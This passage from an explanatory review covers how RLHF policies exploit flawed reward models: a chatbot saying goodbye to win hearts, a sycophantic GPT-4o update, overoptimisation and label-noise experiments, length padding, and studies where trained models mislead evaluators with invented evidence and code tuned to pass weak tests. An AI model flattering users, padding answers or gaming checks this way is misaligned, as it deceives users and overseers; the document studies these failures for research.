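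Another team at Meta trained a chatbot partly on a reward model that predicted which replies users would give a heart emoji. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that the most strongly trained version received 28% more hearts, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye when the user wasn't leaving. In the training data, messages with "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive a heart, probably because people often give one at the end of a pleasant conversation.

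A model can also pass an A/B test despite causing harm that users do not object to. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably contributed to the problem. People in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it within days. The company has since committed to blocking a release over such concerns even when the A/B results look good.

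## Experiments on how reward models are exploited when labels are wrong

When Meta's version 12 failed, the raters, prompts and policy had all changed since earlier versions, so the researchers could only infer what the policy had exploited. In an experiment, researchers can change the labels and keep everything else fixed. They can also decide beforehand what counts as a good answer and measure how far the reward model's score departs from that standard.

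### Overoptimisation with a known standard

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) explains that quality usually rises with the reward model's score at first, but often falls once the policy finds answers that the reward model overrates.

Coste and colleagues observe this exploitation using a method from Gao, Schulman and Hilton. A large reward model, the gold model, labels pairs of answers in place of the raters. Smaller reward models, called proxies, learn from these labels, and the policy trains on a proxy's score. The gold model also scores the policy's answers during training, so the researchers can see when the two scores diverge.

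The simplest way to optimise against a proxy is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The distance from the original model then depends only on n:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the initial policy is 3.2 nats when n is 64 and 8.4 nats when n is 12,500, the largest number of answers that Coste and colleagues sampled. Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further from its starting point.

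### Four rounds with a rater that never changes

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, studies repeated rounds using a gold model as the labeller. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, the gold model labelled the pairs, and the researchers trained a new proxy reward model and then a new policy. The policy had 410 million parameters, the main proxies 70 million and the gold model 7 billion.

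The gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round. The first round's policy fell below a gold score of zero when training pushed it past a KL of about 200, while the fourth round's policy stayed positive at similar KL. Gains slowed after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four in every setting Wolf and colleagues tried.

Fresh answers helped even without more data. A proxy trained on only the latest 1,000 instructions worked much better in the fourth round than in the first. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, but by the fourth round it gave the proxy four times as much data. Sampling from all rounds to keep the amount of data constant worked only slightly better than using the latest round alone, so pooling may have helped mainly by supplying more labels.

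The starting point for each round's policy training also mattered, and restarting from the original model was the most reliable choice. A policy that continued from the end of the previous round could not recover once it had overoptimised, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Retraining the reward model on better labels may therefore not be enough to undo a bad round if training continues from that round's policy.

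Fatigue and drifting standards don't affect the gold model's labels, and the labels cannot be wrong because the gold model's score defines quality. The experiment shows that repeated rounds of labeling correct the reward model's mistakes on unfamiliar answers when the labels are consistent. Human raters can misjudge those answers too, and the reward model then has no correct labels to learn from.

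### Labels flipped at random

Coste and colleagues repeated their experiments with 25% of the gold model's labels flipped, to imitate how often people disagree. These errors were random. The researchers trained five proxies on the same labels, with different random seeds, and combined their scores in three ways: by taking the average, by taking the lowest score, or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement:

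score = average − λ × variance

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. With best-of-n sampling, combining proxies raised the final gold score over a single proxy by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and up to about 75% when they were noisy. With noisy labels, the plain average still led to overoptimisation, but the two cautious methods did not. Under reinforcement learning, a single proxy needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, which noticeably reduced quality, while the cautious methods needed only 0.01.

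These methods work when the proxies make different mistakes, because then at least one of them is likely to give an overrated answer a lower score. But all five learn from the same labels. If many raters had favoured long answers, all five proxies would probably overrate long answers, and the penalty for disagreement would not correct the error.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, flipped between 10% and 50% of the labels in Anthropic's 2022 dataset, again at random, and trained two sizes of reward model. With 10% flipped, the smaller model's accuracy on test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points, but its preference changed on 11% of them. Its average score gap between chosen and rejected answers halved when about 16% of labels were flipped, compared with about 33% for the larger model, which had 2 billion parameters. A developer who monitored only accuracy would probably miss the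 smaller of these changes.

The flipped labels add to errors already in the dataset. If the original labels had the 24.5% error rate estimated from Anthropic's agreement figure, flipping 16% of them would raise it to about 33%. The model Wu calls clean was therefore also trained on many wrong labels.

As the share of flipped labels rose from zero to 30%, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.29. Wu attributes this to growing reliance on surface features. Random flips cannot create a new preference for length, so they probably weakened what the model had learned about quality more than what it had learned about length. A policy trained on the scores could still exploit this by writing longer answers, because length would now decide more comparisons between answers.

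Wu then drew 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used each reward model to select the highest-scoring one. The model trained on unflipped labels was used to evaluate the selected answers. When half the labels had been flipped, picking the highest-scoring answer was no better than picking one at random. The faulty model's own score for the selected answer still rose as more answers were drawn. This doesn't show that the model had learned anything, because the highest of 64 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, whatever the numbers measure.

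Statistical tests could detect flipped labels even when only 10% were flipped, but the tests required either several trained models or a reference known to be clean. Developers rarely have a clean reference.

### Labels that look wrong, and pairs that divide people

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, looked for errors already present in Anthropic's dataset. They trained ten reward models on the same labels in different orders and, for each pair of answers, averaged the gap between the two scores. On about a quarter of the pairs, the average score was higher for the answer the rater had rejected, even though the models had trained on the rater's label. In one such pair, the rater had preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of advice on studying for a test.

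As a check, the researchers had GPT-4 label held-out pairs. Its labels matched 95.6% of the original labels in the 500 pairs where the ten models most strongly supported the label, and 16.4% in the 500 where they most strongly opposed it. The match was 54.4% for pairs where the gap between the models' scores for the two responses was near zero.

Wang and colleagues next divided the training pairs into tenths, ordered by the average gap, and trained a reward model on each. The lowest two tenths produced models that did worse than chance, and the next two produced models close to chance. Reversing the labels in the lowest two tenths made those pairs useful. Some of this follows from how the pairs were selected, because a model trained only on labels that contradict the general pattern will learn the opposite pattern.

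Reversing the labels in the lowest tenth and keeping the rest also made the policy's training more stable. GPT-4 compared the resulting policy with one trained in the ordinary way. On harmlessness, it preferred the new policy in 66% of comparisons and the ordinary one in 10%. On helpfulness, it preferred each in 20% and rated the rest as ties.

These errors arose naturally, so it is unclear how many were random. The method finds labels that disagree with the majority, which works well for careless clicks. But if most raters share a habit, the labels it marks as wrong may come from the few raters without it, and reversing them would make the habit more common in the data.

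In an experiment with targeted errors, Wu reversed either the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps or the 30% with the largest. Reversing the smallest gaps nearly destroyed what the reward models had learned, while reversing the largest left it mostly intact. The Bradley-Terry formula suggests the opposite, because reversing a pair that raters split 55 to 45 changes the score gap implied by its labels from 0.20 to −0.20, while reversing a 95 to 5 split changes it from 2.94 to −2.94. Someone should repeat the experiment before developers rely on it to decide which pairs to check.

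Labels can also be sorted by how much raters agree. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) used OpenAI's 2020 summary comparisons to build four training sets of 2,000 pairs each. One set had the highest agreement between raters, one had the lowest, one deliberately covered a range of agreement, and one was chosen at random. The set covering a range produced the most accurate reward model, and the lowest-agreement set produced the least accurate. However, the test pairs were a random sample, which favours training sets with a similar mix.

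The researchers also compared each model's scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The figures are rank correlations, where 1 means the two rankings match and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
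| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

Gooding and Mansoor conclude that reward models work best when trained on preference data with a range of rater agreement. A small summariser trained with such a reward model scored highest on word overlap with reference summaries, but the reward model was poor at recognising factual consistency. A policy could exploit this weakness by writing relevant, well-organised summaries with false details, and word overlap would not reveal the errors.

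The low-agreement set also mixes careless labels with pairs that really are close, so either could have caused its poor result. That result gives some support to Meta's decision to drop close pairs for Llama 3, but the result for the range suggests keeping a few.

### What a shared habit is worth to the policy

A simple calculation shows why systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones. Take two equally good answers, one longer than the other, on which careful raters split evenly. If 30% of raters click at random, the longer answer still gets half the labels:

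0.70 × 50% + 0.30 × 50% = 50%

The reward model learns no gap, although the random clicks weaken the gaps it learns elsewhere. Now suppose the same 30% always pick the longer answer:

0.70 × 50% + 0.30 × 100% = 65%

The longer answer gains ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62 in score. The policy can collect this reward by padding its answers.

Padding can raise an answer's score even when it makes the answer worse. If 60% of careful raters prefer the shorter answer, the longer one still gets 58% of all labels, and the reward model scores it 0.32 higher. More than 71% of careful raters would have to prefer the shorter answer for the reward model to score it higher.

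Pooling rounds dilutes the error without removing it. If the habit affects only one of four equally large rounds, the longer answer wins 53.75% of the labels overall and the reward model scores it 0.15 higher. Training only on the latest round would produce a gap of 0.62 if that round was the faulty one and no gap otherwise. The 0.15 estimate may be too low, because a reward model that learns a separate standard for each batch could show a gap closer to 0.62 on answers that resemble the faulty round's.

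Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how training turns such a gap into behaviour. Their main example is sycophancy, in which a model endorses a user's false belief, but the mathematics applies equally to padding. With a KL penalty of weight β, the ideal trained policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a share p of the original answers were padded, and padding is worth a fixed score gap, the new share is:

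new share = p × e^(gap/β) / (p × e^(gap/β) + 1 − p)

The table starts from a policy that pads half its answers.

| Penalty weight β | Gap of 0.15 | Gap of 0.62 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 78% |
| 0.1 | 82% | 99.8% |

When the penalty β is 1, the policy pads its answers as often as raters chose the longer answer. With a weaker penalty, the policy pads nearly all its answers even if raters were only modestly biased toward length. If only one round in four is bad, the error is diluted, but the share of padded answers still rises to 82% when β is 0.1.

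If the policy almost never padded its answers before training, training would have little to amplify, at least at first. Whether a behaviour becomes more common depends on the average score gap when training is weak, but a few rare answers with extreme scores can matter more than the average when training is strong. A behaviour can therefore become less common at first and more common later.

Shapira and colleagues measured the score gap between agreeing with a user's mistake and correcting it, across several models, datasets and ways of adding bias. Agreement scored higher on many prompts, and the gap predicted the direction in which the policy moved. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its original level. The developer must know which habit to penalise and be able to detect it in an answer, which is easy for length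 but impossible for a fault nobody has noticed.

### Wrong answers that people approve

A policy can also exploit the limits of what raters can check. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people a few minutes to judge answers that models produced before and after training, on tasks with known answers.

In the first task, a model read a story of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the second task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Each group judged answers to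 250 questions without knowing which version of the model had written them.

For the story questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on human judgments of similar arguments and one on general votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for programming. Evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. This imitates a systematic error, because the reward never depends on the difficult cases.

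| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong judgments, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Story, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

People approved more answers after training, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how flawed rewards can change a policy abruptly, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time on a question with two options, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

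Fatigue or carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the story questions both before and after the model's training. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests.

Before training, arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or quoted irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, they consistently supported one side with more plausible quotations and statistics, some of them invented. Incorrect programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the evaluators' tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed an evaluator's first test.

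As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with true correctness as the reward. Correctness improved, and approval of wrong answers rose much less than it had under the faulty reward. The faulty reward therefore seems to have caused most of the effect, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems with the story task. During training, the software cut the stories to fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened stories and judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened ones lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no story text. As a result, the policy could seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model could reward little except a convincing argument.

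They first used the general reward model and reproduced the original pattern, in which the score rose while correctness fell slightly. They then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and let the policy reason before answering. This time correctness rose from 49% to 72%, and the score rose too.

This shows that the original result depends on the set-up, but it does not isolate the cause. When Chandna and colleagues went back to the shortened stories but kept their other changes, correctness stayed near chance but no longer fell as the score rose. Shortening the stories was not enough by itself to produce the original pattern, so this experiment does not support their claim that the missing information was entirely responsible.

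They also did not repeat the human study, the task-specific reward model or the programming task. About a third of the programming problems were cut short during training, and the limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, so the programming result needs repeating too.

Wen's team replied that limited information is realistic in human evaluation. This is a fair defence of the reward model, since raters often judge answers without checking sources, as Anthropic's did with web links. It is a weaker defence of a policy that could not read most of the story, because a commercial developer would normally treat that as a bug. The evaluators did approve more wrong answers, and the replication does not challenge that measurement. It is unclear how often ordinary preference training produces a model with this effect, especially when correct answers are an easier way to earn the reward.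 Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after preference training, more than 80% of a model's answers received the evaluator's top rating, a 48% increase. In a marketplace scenario, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and statements that were true but misleading. These results support the concern that models learn to exploit mistaken ratings, but they don't show that the misleading language caused the higher ratings.

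### Worse labels in the next round

Collecting new labels corrects a reward model when raters can see what is wrong with the policy's latest answers. If a policy earns high scores by filling its replies with emojis, raters can mark those replies down in the next round. But if raters miss a fault, their new labels will reinforce it. Training then makes answers with that fault more common, so a larger share of the next round's pairs will contain faults that raters cannot see.

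The figures from Wen and colleagues allow an estimate of how much the labels could deteriorate in the next round. This estimate assumes that each pair contains one right and one wrong answer, and that raters compare them as accurately as the evaluators judged single answers. With the general reward model, the share of correct labels would fall from 59.2% to 51.8%, and the score advantage of a right answer would fall from 0.37 to 0.07. With the task-specific reward model, the share of correct labels would fall from 57.1% to 41.5%, and the wrong answer would score 0.34 higher than the right one, so the next policy would earn more reward for wrong answers.

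This is only an illustration, because Wen and colleagues trained for one round, and raters may notice an error more easily when they see both answers side by side. But it does show what a simulation with a perfect rater, such as the one by Wolf and colleagues, leaves out.

Agreement between raters, hidden repeats and old gold questions could all miss this decline in rater accuracy. A more direct test is to have experts relabel a sample from each round without a time limit, then compare how often the raters were right. About 700 pairs from each round would give the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 59.2% to 51.8%.
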